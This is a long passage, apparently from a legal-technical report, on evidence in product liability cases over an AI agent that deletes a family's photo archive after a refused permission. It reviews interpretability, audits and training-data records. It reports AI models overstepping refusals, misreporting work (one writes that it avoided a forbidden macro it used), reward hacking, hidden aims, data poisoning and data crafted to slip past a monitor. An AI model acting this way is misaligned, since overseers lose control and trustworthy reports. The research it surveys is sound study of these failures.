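A developer would most like to show that the deletion came from an unusual input and not from a lasting flaw in the model. But the weights stay the same between sessions, so the computation that led to the deletion can recur for any customer whose input is similar enough. The developer has to show both that the input caused the deletion and that the public was not entitled to expect the agent to handle such an input safely. An explicit instruction from the customer to force the deletion might be enough, but a command that a criminal had hidden in one of the files probably would not be.

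A more modest aim is to rule out one explanation. Suppose the family relies on Article 10(4) and argues that the agent knew it was not allowed to delete the folder and hid what it was doing. Evidence that the agent mistook the refusal for a technical fault would count against this. But an agent that mistakes prohibitions for technical faults is also unsafe, so the family could argue that instead.

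### From a correlation to a cause

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. The simplest tool for reading them is a probe, a small formula that looks for one concept. To build a probe for deception, researchers feed the model a plain statement, such as a fact about blue whales, as if it were the model's own answer. They do this once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive, and record the activations h each time. They then choose a list of weights w and a constant b so that

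p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 after the deceptive instruction and close to 0 after the honest one. Applied to a new text, the formula gives a score for how much its activations resemble the deceptive examples.

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder can be used to look for concepts that researchers have not chosen in advance. It is a second network that learns a very large dictionary of features during training and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "Texas" or "error message".

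Both tools find correlations. If a feature labelled "permission denied" is active when the agent opens the maintenance program, the model has probably detected the refusal, but the feature may have had no influence on what the agent did next. To test for a causal effect, researchers run the model on the same text, suppress or strengthen the feature, and see whether the output changes.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model's answer therefore depended on an intermediate step, Texas, that it never wrote down.

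In the archive case, an expert could replay the step before the deletion 100 times with the features for "the user has approved this" suppressed. If deletions fell from 90 to 5, a mistaken belief in the customer's approval would be a good explanation. The expert should also make equally large changes in random directions, because a large enough change can alter a model's output whatever the feature means.

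### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph maps the steps from an input to an output. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues train a replacement for parts of the model, built from features that people can label. They add correction terms so that the replacement exactly matches the original's output on the text under study. They then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, remove the weakest contributions, and group related features by hand. The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, which may reach the same output by a different route, so they test it with interventions.

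The early graphs left a lot out. Without the correction terms, the largest replacement for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next word as the original in only half of cases. Removing weak contributions made a graph about ten times smaller but lost a fifth of the behaviour it explained. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say even these successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

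The 2025 graphs also did not explain attention, the part of a model that determines which earlier words to draw on. This would matter in the archive case, where an expert would want to know why the agent drew on the customer's request and not on the refusal. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added attention to the graphs four months later. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* introduces ACC++, a newer method that traces the causes of attention in a single run and needs no replacement model.

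The full paper, *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), applied ACC++ to sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Even for this simple task, the mechanism changed systematically with the structure of the sentence. A developer whose map correctly explains one deletion therefore can't assume that the same explanation covers a customer who words the request differently.

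### Setbacks for sparse autoencoders

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help to detect harmful requests, including requests disguised in ways absent from the training data. Ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar disguises. Probes limited to about 20 of the autoencoder's features did well on familiar data but clearly worse on unfamiliar data. Because of this and other disappointing studies, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also reports that simpler techniques matched several of the method's apparent successes.

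*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, raised further doubts using artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features. An autoencoder can look accurate and still lack a feature for whatever caused the harm, so it would prove very little if the developer's expert found no "ignore the prohibition" feature in the archive case.

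In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are weaker at acting on known concepts but powerful at discovering unknown ones. A developer can therefore use them to find leads, which its engineers must then confirm by other means.

### Explaining a single incident

The most useful examples for a court come from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The auditors used natural language autoencoders, a method described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). One copy of the model turns an activation into a short text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

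In one test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which a claimant's lawyer might call a lie. According to the generated explanations, the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on its own result. References to deception appeared in the explanations only at the point where the model wrote its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported the explanation that the model relied on its own result, because that result influenced the output more than the tool's did.

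A developer could offer evidence of this kind in the archive case. The evidence concerns one specific claim, and two different methods point to the same main mechanism. The inference about deception is weaker because it rests only on the generated text.

The audit also shows that explaining a failure can help the claimant instead of the developer. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. It still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", and the generated explanations had referred to Russian even before the word appeared. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. A developer that blamed the word "vodka" would have been wrong,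 and a proper investigation would have given the claimant evidence of a lasting flaw.

Generated explanations also contain a substantial number of false statements. They sometimes quote phrases that are not in the original text, and statements about the model's reasoning are harder to check than quotations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust broad themes more than details, especially themes that recur over several words, and look for confirmation by other methods. An expert would be misusing the tool by presenting a single generated sentence to a judge as the agent's "thought".

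### The model's written reasoning

Reading a model's written reasoning in the incident log takes far less work than examining its internals, but that reasoning can be incomplete. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%.

Those models are now old, and no single figure has replaced their results. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length are generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews evidence that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. It also describes models whose reasoning seems faithful but omits key factors, a problem that varies sharply between model families.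 A developer that relies on its agent's reasoning should therefore measure how faithful that reasoning is on similar tasks.

In a recent example of an omission, Claude Mythos Preview received a training task with the instruction not to use macros, which are small automated scripts. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. Its written output did not mention misleading the grader, but explanations generated from its activations did.

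Researchers can also test written reasoning by intervention. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, inserted mistakes into the reasoning or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answer changed. The models relied heavily on their written reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models self-consistent, describes a different test. The researcher alters, in the prompt, the factor that the reasoning presents as decisive, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

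Suppose the agent wrote "the user has approved this" before it deleted the folder. An expert could remove everything in the conversation that resembles approval and run the session again. If the agent still deletes the folder, the deletion did not depend on its stated reason. The expert would need the same version of the agent but no access to its activations, so the family's expert could run this test as easily as the developer's.

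### Searching for a hidden flaw

The methods described so far start from a known incident. An audit is a broader search for unnoticed harmful tendencies in a model. Researchers test how well audits work by planting a tendency in a model and asking others to find it.

In a 2025 experiment, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden aim of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers. The aim led to odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Three of four teams discovered it. Marks later acknowledged that a plain search of the training data had also worked well, so the result is weaker evidence for interpretability than it first seems.

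Anthropic repeated the exercise in 2026 with an automated auditor that had no access to the training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditor identified the hidden aim in 12–15% of attempts with the new tool and in under 3% without it. The tool improved the results, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts when using it.

In *AuditBench*, a broader trial, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as flattery, invented citations and a secret loyalty to one country. They trained the models not to admit to these behaviours and gave an AI investigator ten guesses at each one.

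| Investigator's tools or target | Share of audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Best tool, which has a second model write varied text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Average over all tools on the hardest group of models | 22.2% |

The best tool did not use the models' internals. Tools that read or changed activations helped mainly on the easiest group, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They also helped in particular cases. With a sparse autoencoder, for example, the investigator found a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 without it, although some other tools did better.

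These rates allow a rough estimate of how much a clean audit should lower a court's confidence that an agent has a hidden flaw. Suppose the court starts out 70% sure, and the auditor never reports a flaw in a sound agent. If the auditor finds 58% of flaws, a clean audit lowers the court's confidence to about 49%. If it finds 22.2%, the figure is about 64%. Even these estimates may be too favourable to the developer because, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, deliberately planted behaviours may be easier to find than flaws that emerge more diffusely. Every model in the trial also had a planted behaviour, so the results do not show how often the investigator would report a flaw in a sound one.

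### A detector that gives no alarm

Suppose the developer in the archive case runs a probe for deceptive planning over the session, and the probe gives no alarm. In tests it caught 95% of sessions with deceptive planning and gave false alarms in 1% of those without. It would therefore miss such planning 5% of the time, and would correctly give no alarm 99% of the time when there was none. The odds that the agent planned to deceive are multiplied by

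0.05 / 0.99 ≈ 0.05

which is the same as dividing them by about 20. A judge who had thought such planning as likely as not should now put it at about 5%.

The 95% comes from cases like those used to build the probe, and the incident may differ from them. If the probe catches only 50% of unfamiliar cases, the multiplier is 0.5 / 0.99, or about half. The judge's estimate then falls only to about 34%.

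Experiments suggest that probes for detecting deception can perform much worse when they aren't trained specifically on the kind of answers they have to judge. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested probes on ten collections of honest and deceptive answers, using a score on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes trained on the same kind of answers they had to judge scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten collections. A general-purpose probe averaged 0.689. It scored 0.374, worse than guessing, on a collection in which models were pressured to deny facts they knew.

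The developer may be unable to say how often its detector catches deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack enough reliably labelled examples of strategic deception to measure a detector's accuracy. A model that says something false may be following a learned reflex or playing a role, or the prompt may have changed what it treats as true. Unless researchers can distinguish these cases from strategic deception, they can't tell which outputs the detector should have flagged.

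The family's expert should also ask whether the 1% false-alarm rate applies per session or per step. If a probe gives false alarms on 1% of steps and the steps are independent, a harmless session of 300 steps will set it off about 95% of the time. The developer could avoid this by raising the score that triggers an alarm, but the probe would then miss more real cases.

Even a perfect interpretability result would rule out only deceptive planning. An agent can destroy a family's photographs without intending to deceive anyone, and the Directive does not require intent to deceive.

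### Explanations chosen by an interested party

Older explanation methods proved easy to manipulate. Two popular ones, LIME and SHAP, make many small changes to an input, such as a loan applicant's age or income, and record how the decision changes. The altered inputs often don't resemble any real applicant. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that exploited this difference. The classifiers judged real people by race or sex but switched to a harmless rule when they detected an altered input, much as Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests, so the explanations often pointed to innocent factors.

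*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that a decision has no uniquely true post-hoc explanation. A company with an interest in the outcome can therefore choose, from several plausible explanations, one that the affected person has no means to contest.

Newer methods avoid part of this problem. Probes and attribution graphs are based on the computation that produced the actual output, so different behavior on altered inputs is not enough to make their results misleading. An intervention also tests a prediction that could turn out to be wrong, and the other side can repeat the test.

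However, the developer still makes many choices when building a probe. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance. A developer could train dozens of probes and present one that raised no alarm. If there were a 30% chance that the developer would have replaced a probe that raised an alarm with one that didn't, the absence of an alarm from the probe with the 95% catch rate would divide the odds of deceptive planning by only about 3, not 20.

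The choice of layer can also hide a finding. In the hidden-aim experiment, a natural language autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the model produced terms for the aim, while one trained two-thirds of the way through did not. The method also takes too many resources to be practical beyond about ten thousand words or word fragments. An agent's session can be much longer, so somebody has to pick the passages to explain.

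Whoever trains the tool can also influence the explanations it produces. One natural language autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, started training from deliberately implausible descriptions. It reconstructed activations almost as accurately as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. A good reconstruction score therefore doesn't guarantee that an explanation is true.

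A court can limit these choices by requiring the developer to name the layer, the passages and the threshold before running the analysis, and by letting the family's expert repeat the work with different ones. A blind trial would be better still, with a neutral expert planting known causes in several copies of the agent and counting how many the developer's expert identifies. It would cost more, but it would measure the error rate of the expert and the tool together.

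### Attribution graphs and the *Daubert* factors

Attribution graphs are a good test of how interpretability evidence would fare under *Daubert*, because researchers have studied them in some detail.

| Factor | In favour of admission | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Interventions can refute a graph | Few tests concern long sessions with an agent |
| Peer review | Related methods have appeared at major conferences | Anthropic published the original papers on its own website |
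| Error rate | Researchers report how closely the replacement matches the model | Nobody knows how often a graph gives the wrong cause of an incident |
| Standards | Published code and guidance help others to repeat the work | Researchers group and label features by judgement |
| Acceptance | Several organisations use the method | Specialists disagree about the value of the features it relies on |

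Testing is the method's strongest point. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and the non-profit EleutherAI. Anthropic took part, so the work was not wholly independent, but a judge would probably give it more weight than a single company's results.

The most serious weakness is the missing error rate. The graphs gave satisfying insight on a quarter of prompts, which does not show that they were right on those prompts or wrong on the rest. If the developer's expert tried to explain 20 deletions and shows the court only the five that made sense, the judge should ask about the other 15.

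Whether the testimony is admissible depends largely on how broad a conclusion the expert draws. A judge could reasonably admit testimony that the agent's belief in the customer's approval contributed to this deletion, if interventions on the same version of the agent support it and the family's expert has repeated them. The same graph would not support testimony that the agent has no tendency to work around refused permissions, because it covers only one input and omits much of what the model computed even for that input.

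## Records of training data

A developer that can't explain a deletion by examining the model's internal computations may try to explain it by how the model was trained. In the archive case, the developer's lawyers might offer records to show that no training example taught the agent to get around a refused permission. Such records can be strong evidence that a later round of training changed a model's behaviour, but they are weak evidence that the original training was harmless.

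### What developers can record

In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict text, and the developer can record the source of each document, the filters it passed and the version of the collection used. For later stages, the developer can keep the example conversations, the ratings people gave to competing answers, and the program that scored the model's attempts in reinforcement learning, along with every change to that program's settings. Engineers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights made at intervals, mainly so they can resume training after a crash.

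In the archive case, the scoring program may matter more than any document. If it gave full marks whenever the disk had enough free space and deducted nothing for overriding a refusal, training would have rewarded the behaviour even if no document described it. The family's expert should ask for the scoring code as well as the documents.

The AI Act already requires most providers of general-purpose models to document where their training data came from and how they selected it. Its postponed rules for high-risk systems will also cover the quality and handling of training data. If a claimant relies on a breach of those rules to raise a presumption of defect, training records will be the most direct evidence that the developer complied.

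A developer might use its records to argue that it never taught the harmful pattern or that it screened its data properly. It might also argue that a customer introduced the pattern by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Under recital 32, proof that nobody taught the pattern is not a sufficient defence. Proof of careful screening would help mainly against an American negligence claim.

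The value of a screening record as evidence depends on how well the filter worked. If a collection contains 30,000 harmful documents and the filter catches 99% of them, 300 get through. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, regardless of the amount of clean data. Those documents were designed to do this, so 300 ordinary harmful documents would probably do less. Even so, a developer can't dismiss the remaining documents just because they are a tiny share of the collection.

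### Narrow flaws with broad effects

Data about one subject can change how a model behaves on others. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although the fine-tuning examples contained only code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Adding harmless data can hide the misalignment caused by harmful training data without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of answers to standard questions were misaligned, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. But a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when asked to answer in a format that resembled the code examples.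 The researchers also trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. These models gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but one gave them in 8.7% of replies to a user who was bored on a fishing trip.

A developer with such a model could truthfully show a court that most of its fine-tuning data was harmless and that the model had passed the standard tests. The family's expert could test the model in similar situations only if they knew what the flawed examples looked like, which is a good reason to disclose the examples themselves and not just the percentage that failed screening.

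An expert who reads the data may still be unable to predict its effect. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would increase a particular fault, such as flattery or deception. The questions covered 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 faults. Leading AI models that read samples of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65, where guessing scores 0.5. The best method scored 0.80 by combining an AI auditor's reading of the data with the model's earlier behaviour and figures on how often each fault arises. The study did not test human experts, but an expert who tells a court that the data could not have caused the behaviour should be asked how often such predictions have proved right.

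*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) argues that the spread of misalignment is more predictable than it first seemed. Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how far each test question lay from the harmful training data in the model's activations. After fine-tuning, the models gave more malicious answers to questions that lay closer to that data. The correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. This figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers reported the layer of each model that gave the best correlation, though they found the pattern in many layers.

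This result may weaken the defense of a developer that knew its data was flawed, because the family can argue that the developer could have predicted where the trouble would appear. The result is less relevant if the developer did not know which of its millions of documents were harmful, since the method measures distance from data already known to be bad.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Developers often train one model on text written by another. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, an effect known as subliminal learning. A search of that training data for mentions of owls would have found nothing.

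The effect extends beyond harmless preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), the teacher cheated at a computer chess game, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained only on number sequences from this teacher tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher, or from a teacher altered at random, tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games.

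Checking the content of ordinary prose in the training data may not help either. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that training a student model on paraphrases by a teacher model that liked dolphins increased the student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to them, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted the preference.

Given these findings, the origin of the data matters more than its wording. The developer should record which model wrote each synthetic example and test that model for unwanted traits. In the archive case, clean training conversations would prove little if an earlier agent that often overrode refusals had written them.

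Records of the data's origin can also help the developer. Subliminal learning mostly occurs when the teacher and student start from the same base model, so records showing that they did not would make this explanation much less likely. The training method also matters. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they updated all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of additional weights. The effect also depended on the hidden instructions. One student trained to prefer wolves named them in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same instructions as the training, but in only 12.9% when it used none. However, Clarke and colleagues saw transfer in one model when they updated all its weights, though it usually faded as training continued.

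### Tracing behaviour to particular examples

Since reading the data can miss its effects, a developer may turn to data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. The most direct way to find out is to remove an example, train the model again and compare the two models. Doing this for every example in a large collection would be far too expensive, so researchers use influence functions to estimate the result without retraining:

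influence(z, q) = ∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(q)

Here z is a training example and q is the behaviour in question, such as the agent's command to delete the folder. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text. The gradient ∇L describes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The Hessian, H, is a table of how those gradients change as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse gives more importance to directions in which the weights can move without much changing the loss on the rest of the training data. An example has a large positive influence if learning it shifts the weights in a direction that also makes the behaviour more likely.

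A model with a single weight, θ, shows how the estimate works. The model always predicts θ, and it is trained on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the loss ½(θ − x)². Training sets θ to their average, 4. To estimate the effect of removing the 10, the method divides that example's gradient, 4 − 10 = −6, by the Hessian, which is 1, and by the number of examples, 4. This gives −1.5, so θ should fall from 4 to 2.5. Retraining without the 10 gives 2. The estimate is wrong because the method treats the removal of a quarter of the data as a very small adjustment.

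Large models introduce further errors. The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights is a table with 49 quintillion entries, too many for any computer to store. A method called EK-FAC treats each layer separately and approximates that layer's part of the table with much smaller tables. The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where no small change in the weights would reduce the loss, but developers usually stop training large models before that point.

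In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) checked such estimates by retraining. They used number sequences to pass a preference for an animal to models with roughly 1, 3 and 7 billion weights, then ranked the training data by estimated influence. They trained one new model on the top tenth and another on the bottom tenth. If the ranking was right, only the first should have acquired the preference.

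EK-FAC scored between 0.25 and 1.30 when it ranked individual tokens (words or parts of words), on a scale where 0 means no difference between the two models and 1 means a difference as large as the full effect of the original training. When it ranked whole examples, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero for three of the nine combinations of model and animal. Simpler methods did worse, and the researchers found no consistent reason why a method worked in one case and failed in another.

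A developer in the archive case might use attribution to find the 100 training examples that most influenced the deletion and tell the court that they all look harmless. This would prove little, because the ranking may be wrong and harmless-looking examples can do harm. If the developer instead retrained the model without those examples and the agent stopped overriding refusals, that would be good evidence that the examples contributed to the behaviour, but it would mostly help the family.

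### Data that is harmless only on its own

Developers usually screen training data in separate batches. Clarke and colleagues show why a clean result for each batch may not hold for the whole collection. A teacher model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 number sequences for a user called Michael. A student model trained only on these sequences never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary sequences written for other users, the student answered in German in 72.0% of cases when the prompt mentioned Michael, and in none when it didn't. Training on only the original 5,000 sequences for the same number of steps produced no German.

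The researchers suggest that the ordinary data helps the student distinguish the name from the number task. The two always appear together in the first 5,000 sequences, so training tends to tie German to the task. The additional sequences contain the task without the name or the hidden influence of German, so training ties German to the name instead.

The same thing happened with a more worrying trait. The team trained a model on answers that exploited a flaw in how they would be graded, with hidden instructions that asked for the exploit. On unrelated questions under those instructions, 6.7% of its answers were misaligned, against 4.3% for the untrained model. When only a fifth of the training examples were exploitative and the rest were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under ordinary instructions it stayed at 4.5%. The language models were small and the researchers constructed the data themselves,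 so nobody knows how often this happens by accident in a large training run.

A filter can also fail when somebody tries to get past it. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told Claude to write data that would misalign a small research model while passing a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor and succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play. The experiment deliberately favoured Claude, so it does not show how much ordinary harmful data gets through.

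A developer that relies on screening should therefore show that it also tested the model trained on the combined data. No current method would let the developer prove that nothing in that data caused the deletion.

### Matching the records to the model

Even complete and harmless training data is no use to the court if the developer trained the agent on something else. In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a way to check this, called proof of training data. The developer hands over the data, the training code and a series of checkpoints. A verifier loads one checkpoint, trains it on the data listed for the next segment and sees whether the result matches the next checkpoint. The developer cannot replace a checkpoint or batch of data later without detection if it lodged a digest of each with an outsider during training, as it can with a chained log.

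The proposal also deals with two ways a developer could cheat. The developer could start from weights that already contain a hidden trait, so the scheme makes the developer commit in advance to the random numbers that set the starting weights. The developer could also list data that it never used. Models temporarily predict recently seen examples better than similar examples they haven't seen, so a verifier can look for this improvement without repeating the training.

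Checking the records mainly takes computing time. If a verifier repeats 20 randomly chosen segments of a 1,000-segment training run, the check takes about 2% of the original computing time. If the records of 100 segments are false, the verifier has about an 88% chance of catching at least one. If only one segment's records are false, the chance is 2%, and one segment might be enough to hide a small set of harmful examples. Fine-tuning usually takes far less computing time than the original training, so a court could reasonably have an expert repeat all of it.

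An honest repetition of the training may not match the original exactly, because chips can differ in how they round numbers and the order in which they add them. The verifier must allow for small differences, and a dishonest developer could hide small changes among them. In 2024 Srivastava, Arora and Boneh achieved exact matches across three types of Nvidia chip, but their largest language model, GPT-2, had only 117 million weights.

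The final checkpoint must also match the weights named in the incident log. A developer that starts keeping records only after a claim cannot create commitments retroactively, but it can still let an expert repeat the training from the data and checkpoints it has. Even a perfect match would only authenticate the data, and that data could still have caused the behaviour.

### Inspection in copyright cases

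Copyright disputes are the best practical precedent for letting an opponent examine training data. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let lawyers for a group of authors inspect its data at its San Francisco office, on a secured computer without internet access. A court could use a similar arrangement in a product liability case to protect trade secrets and personal data.

Searching the training data would be harder for the family than for an author, who can look for sentences from a particular book. Even that can take a long time, as the New York Times's search of OpenAI's data shows. With no particular sentence to find, the family's expert could look for conversations in which an assistant overrides a refusal, but the cause might be a scoring rule, or data that never mentions permissions. The expert would therefore need both access to the data and enough computing power to analyse it and run training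 experiments.

Some copyright scholars want to make the developer prove where its model came from. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, are concerned that when a model is trained on the output of earlier models, the original author's words may no longer be recognisable in what it writes. They argue that the public summary of training content required by the AI Act would not be enough to trace those words.

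Under their proposal, a court must first find that the training of the earlier model infringed copyright. If the claimant then presents initial evidence that the later model derives principally from the earlier one, the court presumes that the later model is tainted. The developer can rebut the presumption by proving that the later model came from lawful, independent sources that an auditor can check. Alternatively, it can show that it rebuilt the model or made it unlearn the material, and confirm this with tests whose plan it registered in advance. No legislature has adopted the proposal, and its authors acknowledge the objection that it could discourage useful innovation.

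Proof that training data came from clean sources makes more sense as a defense in copyright law than in product liability. A copyright claim alleges that the developer copied the work, so proof that the developer used other sources can answer it. But an AI agent trained entirely on licensed, carefully screened data can still delete a family's photographs. The second route, which combines a repair with tests of the result, would be a better model for rebutting a presumption of defect.

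### Before and after a modification

Training records are most useful when the parties disagree about which round of training introduced a behaviour. Suppose the company that sold the archive agent had licensed a model from another developer and fine-tuned it on recordings of technicians clearing disks. Some technicians had used administrator tools to override refusals. The model's developer says the behaviour came from those recordings, and it still has the checkpoint from before fine-tuning.

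An expert could give both versions the same 1,000 tasks with a refused deletion. If the original overrode the refusal 3 times and the fine-tuned version 90 times, the fine-tuning would be the obvious explanation. But almost any further training changes a model a little, so Chen and colleagues counted a fault as new only if the increase was statistically significant and larger than the change that harmless fine-tuning caused in the same model. The expert should likewise fine-tune the original on harmless data and repeat the test. If that version overrode 10 refusals, the recordings would still be the best explanation for most of the 90.

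Training another version on the recordings without the overrides would test the explanation directly. If its failures also fell to about 10, the court would have strong evidence that the overrides caused the increase. This evidence is fairly hard to manipulate because the seller's expert can repeat every step with the same checkpoints and data. The model's developer could still choose tasks its original model does well on, so the seller's expert should choose some of the tasks.

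The original model may also have had the tendency already. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless conversations. The models could then pass the standard tests but still gave misaligned answers to prompts that resembled the code. The seller could argue that its recordings had only exposed a fault that the developer's safety training had hidden. To answer that argument, the expert would have to test the original model under conditions close to those of the accident.

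Even a convincing comparison shows only which round of training caused the behaviour. Which company must compensate the family depends on the rules for those who modify a product. If nobody kept the original checkpoint, the expert would have to reconstruct it from the training data, and for a large model that could cost far more than the claim is worth.

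## Evidence that something else caused the harm

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can show where a behaviour came from, but not whether that behaviour caused a particular harm. A developer that cannot disprove a defect may still argue that something else caused the harm, such as another program, the user, or an illness the user already had. Its best evidence is often a replay, in which an expert recreates the session many times, changes one thing, and checks whether the harm still occurs.

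### Two causal links

A defect causes harm in two steps. It produces an output, which may be text or an action, and that output injures someone or destroys something. In the archive case, the developer could dispute the first step by arguing that the agent deleted the folder because another company's extension (an add-on that gives the agent new tools) had misled it. The developer could dispute the second step by arguing that the disk was failing and the photographs were already unreadable.

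The presumption in Article 10(3) covers both steps, because it presumes the whole causal link from the defect to the damage. Lost files are typical of an agent that carries out deletions that were refused, so the developer could hardly claim that this defect doesn't usually cause this kind of damage. To rebut the presumption, it would need evidence about this disk and this session, such as error reports from before the deletion. Showing that disks often fail would not be enough.

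Under Article 10(4), another explanation that is more probable can prevent a presumption of causation by making the causal link unlikely. Under Article 10(2)(c), the developer may be able to prevent a presumption of defectiveness by raising serious doubt about whether the malfunction caused the damage.

### How a replay works

The expert first restores the state recorded in the incident log, including any extensions, and runs the session many times without changing anything. If the agent never deletes the folder, either the failure is very rare or the reconstruction lacks whatever caused it, and there is no point in comparing versions. If it sometimes does, the expert changes one factor, repeats the runs and compares the two deletion rates.

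A single re-run proves little, because one different word chosen at random early in a session can change what an agent does later. Suppose the agent deletes the folder in 4% of replays. A developer that re-ran the session once for the judge would have a 96% chance of showing no deletion. That result should lower the judge's belief in a defect of this size only from 70% to about 69%. The expert would need 74 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one deletion.

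Saving the random seed can help reproduce the original session, but the comparison still needs many runs. Removing the extension changes the text the model receives, so the same random numbers lead to different words, and a comparison of one run with the extension and one without could come out either way by chance.

Replay becomes harder as time passes. Developers retire old models, and if nobody kept the weights, an expert can only test a successor. Outside services also change, so a web page may have new text and the extension may have a new version. The expert can play back the services' logged replies, but only while the agent repeats its original actions. If it takes a different action, the log has no reply to it, and a person or another program has to invent one.

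An expert can check whether a restored model is the right one by giving it the logged text and calculating the probability it assigns to each word that the original agent wrote. If the model gives many of those words a probability near zero, its weights, instructions or settings differ from those used that day.

### How much of the risk came from the extension

Suppose the customer in the archive case had installed the extension a week earlier. With it, the agent deletes the archive in 40 of 1,000 replays. Without it, the agent does so in 2 of 1,000. The attributable share of the risk is the part that disappears when the extension does:

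(0.040 − 0.002) / 0.040 = 95%

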